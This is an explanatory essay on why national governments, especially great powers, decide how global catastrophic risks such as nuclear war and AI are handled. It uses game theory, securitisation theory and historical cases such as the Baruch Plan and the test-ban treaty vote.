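# States and global catastrophic risks: why governments decide what international cooperation can achieve

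## Why states hold the decisive powers over global catastrophic risks

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could severely harm people across the world, or even cause human extinction. The main examples include nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Because no government rules the whole world, how these dangers are handled depends mostly on national governments, especially a few powerful ones, and on whether they cooperate. Scholars who study the problem draw mainly on international relations, the study of dealings between states, and on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

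Definitions of global catastrophic risk differ. US law, in *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and reserves the term "existential risk" for outcomes that would end in human extinction. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024), a survey of the world's rules on these dangers as of 2019, counts a risk as globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population or more. With eight billion people alive, that means at least 800 million deaths, far more than in either world war. The broader US definition suits a discussion of cooperation better, because governments have to act before anyone knows the death toll.

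The same US legislation ordered an assessment of these risks, which Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried out at RAND, an American research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* compares six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. Human decisions do not cause asteroid impacts or supereruptions, and both are rare. An asteroid about three kilometres wide, large enough for global devastation, hits the Earth roughly once in ten million years, and a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years. Willis and colleagues expect both risks to stay level or fall over the coming decade. Human activity appears to be increasing the other four risks, though for AI the uncertainty is too large to say by how much. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century range from negligible to above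 80 percent, and decision-makers can change the actual risk quickly. Willis and colleagues identify the maturity of global governance as one of four factors that drive the overall trend.

Other lists differ slightly. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Rockström, Denton and colleagues, 2025), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, adds the collapse of biodiversity and covers AI only in its use in military decisions.

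### What makes a state

The *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933) defines a state as having a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Only sixteen countries, all in the Americas, have ratified it, but its four criteria have become the usual starting point worldwide for deciding what counts as a state.

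Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority at home and its freedom from outside command. The political scientist Stephen Krasner divides it into four kinds, and *What if states don't listen?*, an essay on governments and existential risk, applies them to global dangers. Domestic sovereignty is actual control of the country by an authority inside it; Somalia lost it when its central government fell in 1991. Interdependence sovereignty is control over what crosses the border. A government that cannot keep out a new virus lacks it, at least for that purpose. International legal sovereignty is formal recognition by other states. Most states withhold it from Taiwan, although Taiwan has an independent government. Westphalian sovereignty means that no outside authority has a say in how the country runs itself. A government gives up a little of it when it borrows from the International Monetary Fund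 on condition that it sets up, say, an anti-corruption commission.

The essay treats all four as necessary for a state to be sovereign, which is stricter than practice. Krasner's *Sovereignty* argues that states have never been as sovereign as some people suppose, because rulers care about staying in power and break the norms when it helps them do so. He calls this "organized hypocrisy". His *Sharing Sovereignty* argues that the conventional rules of recognition and non-intervention no longer work at all for states that have collapsed.

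One state can also control territory that legally belongs to another. Russia controls Crimea in fact (de facto) without an internationally recognised right to it (de jure). Control in fact matters more for catastrophic risks, because whoever runs a missile base or a laboratory decides what happens in it, regardless of whether other governments recognise the border.

### No authority above states

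Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Most states keep most of their agreements most of the time, but no world police force can compel a state that refuses. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses to global catastrophic risks, or even to foresee them. International institutions also constrain rulers less than domestic ones do, as Krasner points out, and because power is so uneven, strong states can coerce weak ones.

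International law reflects the anarchy among states, because a treaty binds a state only if the state consents, normally by ratifying the text under its own constitutional procedures. The state can usually withdraw later. The Montevideo Convention is typical. Each government had to ratify it at home, and any party may withdraw on one year's notice, after which the treaty still binds the others. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons, also allows withdrawal, on three months' notice, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was using this provision.

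Some international rules bind even states that never signed them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and Rhodes and Kemp note that states accept it as customary international law, which applies to every state. The United Nations Security Council, the nearest thing to a world authority, can also issue orders that bind all UN members. It used that power in 2004 to pass Resolution 1540, which aims to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from non-state groups. But governments accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto any such order, so the Council cannot act against the states that matter most.

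### Ownership, jurisdiction and enforcement

The argument that states are decisive has three parts. States own or license many of the dangerous capabilities, they have jurisdiction over the people and companies that have the rest, and every remedy must go through their laws and officials. *What if states don't listen?* makes a version of this argument. The three parts are not equally strong.

State ownership is clearest with nuclear weapons. Until very recently, only states could produce and use weapons of mass destruction, and governments have decided whether their countries have them. Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, his people would get their own even if they had to go hungry. Pakistan tested one in 1998. Ownership gives states less power over newer technologies. Private companies build the most capable AI models, and modern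 biology has put dangerous techniques within reach of groups far smaller than a national weapons programme.

Those companies and groups still have to operate somewhere, and under the Montevideo Convention a state's jurisdiction covers all the inhabitants of its territory, foreigners as well as nationals. A government can inspect, license or close a laboratory or data centre, or choose not to. *What if states don't listen?* describes a hypothetical state that lets researchers with bad intentions settle there, knowing that nobody will prosecute them. Jurisdiction also stops at the border, so no single government can regulate work spread across many countries. Rhodes and Kemp cite a 2017 survey that found 45 projects aiming at human-level AI in 30 countries, with only 15 of the projects directly involved in safety research.

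The need for enforcement is the hardest reason to dispute. The essay divides any policy against existential risk into four phases: understanding the problem, devising a solution, passing it into law, and enforcing the law. Scientists and charities can do much of the work in the first two phases, but the rest falls to governments. Willis and colleagues list remedies that require public authority, including cutting nuclear arsenals, evacuating populations and stockpiling food on a national scale. Even studying the dangers took an act of Congress, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security to work with sixteen other parts of the US government, among them the State Department, NASA and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

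States still matter to the international effort to find and track asteroids, even though scientists run most of it. Many of those scientists work in national space agencies, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew.

A state may fail to carry out a remedy because it doesn't understand the danger, lacks the money or skill, or sees too little benefit for itself. Research, aid and persuasion can help with those problems. But according to the essay, almost nobody plans for a government that understands the danger, could act, and refuses. Between July 2005 and December 2007, Indonesia reported 116 human cases of H5N1 influenza, with a fatality rate of 81 percent, and its government barred scientists from sharing the virus samples with laboratories abroad. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, depends on largely voluntary cooperation and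 could not take the samples.

The essay concludes that many strategies for reducing existential risk are unworkable without some restriction of state sovereignty. That may be true, but proposing the restriction as a remedy is circular. With no authority above states, it would require either the consent of the states concerned or other states willing and able to impose it. The three grounds show that governments can block nearly any solution. Companies and experts also have power, but they use it inside some state's territory.

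### Which states count most

All states are equal in law, and the Montevideo Convention provides that a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them. In practice, a few states have far more influence over global dangers than the rest, and scholars disagree about how to identify them. According to a summary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, the political scientist Jack Levy considered two criteria besides military strength: whether a state counts the order of the whole international system among its own interests, and whether other great powers treat it roughly as an equal. By the last criterion, Russia lost standing in 2014 when it was expelled from the Group of Eight, a club of leading economies.

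Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar who died in 2023, developed a theory of why governments fail to act on threats to humanity. He also proposed a different test for great powers, under which a state qualifies if its own national capabilities threaten humanity's survival. Haydn Belfield's *Nathan Sears* (2023) summarizes the test as "who can destroy the world?" In a 2021 paper, Sears applied it to China, France, Germany, India, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and to three threats: nuclear war, climate change and AI.

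Of the eight countries Sears assessed, only the United States, China and Russia passed. To pass, a country must have enough destructive capability to threaten humanity alone, so contributing to a danger is not enough. The other five all emit greenhouse gases, and three of them, Britain, France and India, have nuclear weapons, but Sears judged that none met this standard. Status and reputation are not criteria, so Russia's removal from the Group of Eight does not affect the result.

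The test leaves out pandemics, where a small country with one careless laboratory might do immense harm. It also measures the power to destroy, which is different from the power to prevent. The two are linked, because if one state's arsenal or emissions can threaten everyone, an agreement without that state leaves the threat in place. In practical terms, a great power is therefore a state strong enough that no worldwide arrangement on a given danger can work against its will.

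Great powers do sometimes submit to rules. *What if states don't listen?* cites the World Trade Organization, where the United States has lost nearly half of its cases and China a third. The essay argues that they respected the rulings because they broadly accepted the system of free trade, so the example is weaker evidence that powerful states would obey rules they do not want.

### Two games

Suppose two rival states, A and B, can each hold back from a dangerous technology or race to develop it. In the tables below each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher numbers are better. Here is the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating:

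| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore races in either case, B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 by both holding back. Better communication does not help by itself, because A would still gain by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back.

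In a coordination game each side wants to cooperate if, and only if, it expects the other to do so. To get one from the table above, it is enough to swap the 3s and the 4s:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B holds back. Holding back earns A an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one half. Mutual restraint can then last without enforcement, but so can a race, if each side thinks the other will probably race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns exactly one point more than holding back at every value of *p*.

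Much of the disagreement about cooperation is over which table fits. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), argues that a state falling behind might attack before its rival finished, and that mutual restraint is therefore in the interest of all the states involved. In the first table, the risk of such an attack lowers the value of racing alone. If that value falls from 4 to below 3, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. But governments act on what they believe the payoffs are, and one that expected to win quickly and unharmed would still value racing alone at 4.

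### What the main schools expect

*International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in international relations, compares the field's three main schools of thought. Realists expect little lasting cooperation. States have no higher authority to protect them, so they must look after their own survival, and they can never be certain what others intend. They therefore expect cheating and watch relative gains, meaning how much they get compared with a rival. Mearsheimer (2024), a leading realist, holds that the possibility of great-power war dominates international politics and that competition among the great powers is growing more intense. Concern for relative gains can turn even a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. In the second table, mutual restraint gives A 4 points and no lead, while racing against a restrained B gives A 3 points and a lead of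 2. If A values each point of lead at more than half a point of its own payoff, it will prefer to race.

Neoliberal institutionalists start from the same dilemma but note that states face it repeatedly. Suppose each side holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. Using the first table, a state that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. If it gives each round a fraction *d* of the weight of the one before, the later losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*). These losses at least cancel the gain when *d* is one half or more, so the state has no reason to cheat. Institutions help by linking issues so that, for example, a country that breaks an arms agreement faces higher tariffs. Institutionalists also think that states care about absolute gains (what they get regardless of what others get), especially in areas such as health, finance and climate. Their argument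 is weakest where one act of cheating could cause a catastrophe or give the cheater a permanent lead, because there may then be no later round in which to punish it.

Constructivists question the payoffs themselves. They hold that states create anarchy through shared ideas and habits, for instance each time a government invokes national sovereignty or rejects an international court. Alexander Wendt, a prominent constructivist, distinguishes three cultures of anarchy: Hobbesian, in which states see each other as enemies; Lockean, in which they are rivals; and Kantian, in which they are friends. Cooperation gets easier as states move from enemies to rivals to friends. National interests can change too. Nineteenth-century great powers often counted their colonies as part of their national interests, and few states think that way today. The essay credits a moral taboo against chemical weapons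 with leading to the treaty that bans them, and suggests that people worried about existential risks should try to shape norms in the same way. But the change in attitudes to colonies took generations, and some of the technologies in question are moving much faster.

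## How governments weigh a danger to humanity against national security

A country's position comes out of arguments among presidents, legislators, generals, officials and voters, who often disagree about whether a danger to everyone should count for more than an advantage over a rival. Payoff tables in game theory leave out these disagreements and represent each state as a single player with clear goals.

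### Bargaining at two tables

In 1988 the American political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the people at home whose approval the deal needs, such as a legislature, a ruling party or the armed forces. Putnam called all the deals these people would approve the country's "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

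Suppose countries A and B are negotiating how many foreign inspections each must admit every year. A simple majority of A's legislators, who fear cheating, would approve any treaty with at least 10 inspections, and B's ruling party would accept up to 15, so any number from 10 to 15 would work. But if A's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, and the additional legislators needed insist on at least 20, no number satisfies both countries, even though both leaders and most of A's legislators want a treaty.

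A small win-set can also help a negotiator. If A's legislators insist on 14 inspections, A's negotiator can truthfully tell B that 10 will not pass, and B must give way or go without a treaty. A dictator who answers to few people at home can ratify more easily but cannot use domestic opposition as a reason to refuse concessions. Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a leader makes a promise in good faith and then cannot get it ratified. The prisoner's dilemma excludes this kind of failure because its players always carry out their choices.

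A clear example is the US Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. President Bill Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996, and about 150 states had signed it by the time the Senate voted. Ratification required the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them attended. On 13 October 1999, 48 senators voted in favour, 51 voted against, and one answered "present". Four Republicans supported the treaty, and no Democrat opposed it.

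Opponents of the test ban treaty argued that other countries could hide small explosions, and that without tests the United States could not be sure its own ageing weapons still worked. Supporters replied that the United States had carried out over a thousand tests, more than any other country, so a worldwide halt would preserve its lead. Party tactics mattered as much as the arguments. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held the treaty back for two years while he pressed for votes on two other agreements, about missile defence and climate change. Another Republican, Jon Kyl, quietly gathered enough votes to defeat it. When Democrats demanded a debate, the Republican leadership scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice. Clinton asked for a postponement, as did sixty-two senators in a signed letter, but a handful of opponents blocked the delay. Polls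 at the time showed that about four in five Americans supported a test ban.

The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including the United States, have ratified it, so 34 senators can keep it out of force for the whole world. Senate approval would not have been enough, because other named states, including China and India, have not ratified it either. The treaty would have bound the United States to a policy it already followed, since it had stopped testing in 1992 and did not resume for at least a quarter of a century after the vote.

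### Fear for humanity and fear of a rival

Putnam's model takes the preferences of legislators and generals as given. In 1999 both camps argued mostly about American security, and few senators treated the danger nuclear war poses to humanity as more important. Nathan Sears, who proposed judging great powers by their capacity to destroy humanity, explains in his doctoral dissertation why governments so often put national security first.

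Sears started from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others developed in the 1990s. According to the theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority declares it a threat to the survival of something valued and the relevant audience agrees. This legitimises measures that would normally be unacceptable. The size of the harm alone does not determine whether an issue is treated this way. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay that applies Sears's work to AI, gives the example of a coal plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if a missile from the same place killed five people, the neighbour might seriously consider bombing the launch site.

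The threat is usually to a state, but when it is to humanity as a whole, the theory calls this "macrosecuritisation". Sears asked why macrosecuritisation usually fails. In his account, scientists, officials or others who have a reasonable claim to speak on a danger present it as a threat to human survival and propose extraordinary action. No world authority exists to accept their case on humanity's behalf, so they must persuade the great powers. Inside each great power, they compete with people who see the same danger, or the technology behind it, as a reason to fear a rival. Those who fear for humanity favour mutual restraint and shared control, while those who fear a rival want to get ahead of it. If the second group prevails, the great powers compete and the danger remains.

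Sears identified three conditions that decide which fear wins:

- The stability of the balance of power. When the ranking of the great powers is changing, or a new weapon could change it, each government has more reason to worry about its position.
- The power and interests of the groups at home that argue for each view. Armed forces, weapons laboratories and industries may gain from a national programme, while scientists and peace movements may have little access to decision-makers.
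- What leaders themselves believe about the threat, and about their rival.

*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten attempts at macrosecuritisation that Sears examined. Four succeeded at least in part, and they concerned the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The six failures concerned international control of atomic energy, a ban on nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI. The essay criticises *Situational Awareness* (2024), in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence a matter of national security that the United States must win. *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

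In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Haydn Belfield doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also suggests that Sears overlooked a good example of great-power agreement, the control of anti-ballistic missiles.

### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

In the earliest of Sears's cases, a great power came closest to offering to give up a decisive weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the idea of international control to 1944, before the atomic bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project and negotiate. Two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four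 years.

In December 1945, four months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets surprised the Americans by cooperating, but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on matters of security. The Soviet Union had a veto there, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States.

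A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, drew up the American position. Its technical advisers, chaired by David Lilienthal and with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as the leading scientist, concluded that inspection alone would never work as long as nations ran their own dangerous plants. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. It would also do its own research, because an agency that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats. Countries could operate power stations under licence, using fuel treated so that nobody could make bombs from it, which the advisers wrongly believed was possible.

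*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) warned that giving the Authority a total monopoly would disrupt so much of American industry that it might make international control impossible to achieve. The Authority would spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would have all of them if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and facilities in stages and would keep working on weapons until the Authority existed. The report deliberately left out how to punish violators, because its drafters did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

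President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan. The Department of Energy's historians describe enforcement as Baruch's one major change. He demanded guaranteed punishment for violations, with no Security Council veto. Zaidi and Dafoe identify two other important changes. Baruch left mining and refining largely to private companies, and he made a survey of Soviet resources the first step. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information while the United States gave up almost nothing, and the Americans could then have withdrawn, losing little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch called his plan "the last, best hope of earth" when he presented it to the commission on 14 June 1946.

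Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order. States would first sign a convention against making, holding or using atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would discuss how to check compliance only after that. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed in return for a promise it couldn't verify.

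According to the Department of Energy, neither side showed any inclination to move over the next six months. But papers from Stalin's archive, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show some movement on the Soviet side. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation complained that the delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved on 9 November. This was a small step, since the veto would still have applied, and Molotov had just denounced Baruch's plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Baruch was no more flexible. According to Time's *Atomic Age*, written later in the talks, he seemed to regard any suggested change to his plan as an outrage, and most of the commission's twelve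 members opposed his wish for an immediate vote.

Baruch won the vote on 30 December 1946 by ten to nothing, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune's report in the Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan still needed the approval of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and the Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, records that the commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948 and that the talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb by then.

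### Does the theory explain more than distrust?

A simpler explanation is that each government would have accepted international control if it had trusted the other to comply. This accounts well for the quarrel over the order of steps, in which each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Americans would not disarm before inspection, and the Soviets would not open their country while the Americans kept their bombs.

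But distrust of this kind matters only if both sides want an agreement, and Stalin probably did not. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Better guarantees against American cheating would not have changed that, because Stalin feared a rival with a monopoly on the weapon, whether or not that rival kept its promises.

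The facts fit Sears's three conditions. The balance of power was unsettled. The United States was bringing its troops home from Europe while Soviet forces remained there, and Wu describes American leaders trying to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army. In domestic politics, scientists shaped the Acheson-Lilienthal report, but the government chose a negotiator who was more concerned with enforcement and private industry. As for leaders' beliefs, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea.

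The theory is most useful for explaining American policy, which changed in ways that distrust of the Soviet Union alone cannot explain. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, began as a hardliner but came to support cooperation late in 1945, after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage in talks with the Soviets. Within months the government had endorsed a plan for giving up its nuclear monopoly, then handed the plan to Bernard Baruch, who made it harder to accept. These decisions depended on who had influence in Washington. Oppenheimer later complained that Baruch's plan was "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and that American leaders should have approached the Soviet leadership directly.

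The theory explains less about the Soviet side. Stalin made the decision alone, and there is little sign of a contest between two views of the danger, so saying that the national view won adds little to saying that he wanted a bomb. All three conditions also favored the same outcome in 1946, so it is impossible to tell from this case which of them mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe judge the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The original Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have been unlikely to succeed, because it required a foreign body to own mines and plants on Soviet soil.

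The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a better test, because the great powers distrusted each other and agreed anyway. It shows that distrust alone does not prevent agreement. It is weaker evidence that concern for humanity was decisive, because keeping other countries from getting the bomb also served both superpowers' national interests.

In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) offer another explanation, based on how governments think about time. They argue that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that the world will go on indefinitely. People who warn that humanity could end therefore seem to attack the system, and officials respond by treating nuclear weapons or climate change as something humanity can live with forever. The authors find this pattern in the atomic debates of the 1940s and in climate talks between 1987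 and 1992. Their explanation plausibly describes officials' habits, but governments with the same habits agreed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, so it cannot by itself explain why some warnings succeed.

### How reliance on the bomb became permanent

The failure of 1946 was hard to reverse. The United States and the Soviet Union together had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, asks why later governments did not correct the mistake once the danger was clear. His article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears and identifies two features of nuclear weapons that made them hard to give up.

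One factor is timing. When the atomic bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity or required extraordinary measures. By the time most of them agreed that it did, armed forces, alliances and defence plans depended on it. This illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its dangers are least understood, and is hard to remove by the time they are clear. Florian Rabitz, who studies how states regulate technology together, describes a similar trap. Uncertainty prevents strong agreements on new technologies, and although cooperation becomes easier with time, lock-in then hinders it.

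The other feature is how nuclear deterrence spreads risk over time. Many people believe that it makes major wars rarer but would lead to a far worse war if it failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of failure is 1 percent a year. The chance that it fails is then 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent, during a president's four-year term, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, over a century. Each government enjoys the benefits now and leaves most of the expected harm to other countries and later generations. Each new government faces the same choice, so governments can keep relying on deterrence until it fails.

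Rendall does not think voters make this calculation coldly. In his summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, he cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, yet few named it among their country's biggest problems. They saw it as a distant danger they could do nothing about. He expects the same trap with climate engineering. If governments cooled the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, they might feel free to keep emitting greenhouse gases, and temperatures could soar if a war or pandemic stopped the spraying. He is less sure about AI, because many people expect its danger to pass once developers have aligned it with human aims. That solution might be partial or might not last.

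The lock-in is only partial. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But the five states that had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature all still have them and rely on them, and the remaining weapons are more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Who speaks for humanity

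Sears wanted governments to adopt "existential security", which would put the survival of humanity at the centre of security policy. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, welcome the attempt but think it could be dangerous. Somebody has to decide what counts as humanity and what threatens it, and people who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others from it. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be remote and uncertain. If governments may take emergency measures against every risk, the emergency has no obvious end. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to surveillance of the whole planet. They mainly fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of dominant states in humanity's name.

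The events of 1946 partly support this objection. Baruch spoke of a choice between world peace and world destruction while offering terms that protected the American lead. Gromyko's draft called violations a "crime against humanity" while Soviet scientists were working on a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Sears counts as a partial success, let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them.

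Sears had seen part of the problem himself. In a 2020 conversation that Belfield recalls, he asked "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitted that his own work had glossed over differences. His remedy in *Existential security* (Sears, 2020) was also milder than a world police force, relying on mutual restraint and resilience, with states and global institutions as the main actors. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further and argues that existential security can succeed only if states come to see it as part of their national interest. On that view, nobody needs authority to speak for humanity, because each government only has to recognise that its country would not survive the catastrophe either. This addresses the fear of a world sovereign better than the fear of domination, since strong states can still press weak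 ones into unequal bargains. A fairer arrangement would at least hold strong states to the limits they set for others.

Some scholars would rather avoid the language of survival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* recommends managing AI through ordinary policymaking and risk management, on the grounds that this leads to more lasting cooperation. Most technologies are governed this way, and rules on testing or reporting do not need an emergency. But ordinary politics seldom produces proposals as drastic as a great power's offer to surrender its most powerful weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that such proposals get a serious hearing when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics is already in crisis, and that support for them can be brief and insincere.

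## Why rival states take risks that neither wants

Stalin wanted his own bomb regardless of guarantees, but even governments that want only safety can end up in an arms race. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the best-known account of this problem, which scholars call the security dilemma. When a state builds up its forces to protect itself, its neighbours usually become less safe, because no higher authority can guarantee that those forces will not be used against them. The neighbours arm in reply, and the first state then faces more weapons than it did before.

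According to Jervis, the dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state that fortifies its border when defenders usually win alarms nobody. If attackers usually win and every weapon can be used to attack or defend, each side has to treat the other's precautions as possible preparations for war, and waiting is dangerous.

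Experts disagree about where advanced AI falls on either scale. Some expect it to favour attackers, for example by helping them design biological weapons or find an enemy's missile submarines. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, says that outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That seems too hopeful, because serving customers, training stronger models and doing safety research all use the same chips, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) points out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung 2026) observes that AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, and experts often misjudge what a given system can do.

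The concern with relative gains that realists describe can also spoil bargains that would benefit both sides. Kenneth Waltz, in a passage quoted in an Open University course, wrote that states may refuse even large shared gains while each fears "how the other will use its increased capabilities". In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco used this fear to argue that neoliberal institutionalists had misunderstood how anarchy discourages states from cooperating.

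Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) is more encouraging. He found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two rivals but matter much less when there are more. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and a deal between A and B gives A 3 points and B 4. A falls one point behind B but moves three points ahead of each of the other eight. If A and B were the only countries, A would only have fallen behind. Unfortunately, the United States and China lead the rest of the world in AI by so much that their rivalry is close to a two-country case.

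### When haste costs safety

Jervis was mainly concerned with weapons that are dangerous once used, but some technologies can also cause a disaster during development or testing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, give the example of the first atomic bomb. The physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, and Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail. Yet the test went ahead two months after Germany surrendered, so a race can continue at the same pace after the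 rival has dropped out.

An example with invented numbers shows how such a race affects incentives. Countries A and B can each develop a powerful technology carefully or race to develop it first. Leading is worth 100, following is worth 40, and a catastrophe, which ruins both countries, is worth 0. A country that races against a careful rival always leads. If both make the same choice, each leads half the time, for an average value of 70. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one races and 35 percent if both race.

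If both are careful, each can expect 0.95 × 70, or 66.5. If A alone races, A can expect 0.80 × 100, or 80, and B can expect 0.80 × 40, or 32. If both race, each can expect 0.65 × 70, or 45.5.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 66.5, 66.5 | 32, 80 |
| A races | 80, 32 | 45.5, 45.5 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, accept seven times the risk they would have faced if both had been careful, and end up worse off by their own standards.

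The table below shows each country's payoffs when the two governments' beliefs change. In each pair, the first number is the country's payoff from being careful and the second is its payoff from racing.

| Risk if one races / both race | Value of following | Rival is careful | Rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 35% | 40 | 66.5 or 80 | 32 or 45.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% / 60% | 40 | 66.5 or 60 | 24 or 28 | Coordination game |
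| 40% / 60% | 80 | 85.5 or 60 | 48 or 36 | Care is always better |

With the higher risks, a country does best to be careful if its rival is careful, but still does best to race if its rival races. It should then be careful if it thinks its rival is more than about 38 percent likely to be careful. If coming second is also tolerable, being careful is better whatever the rival does, so neither country needs to trust the other.

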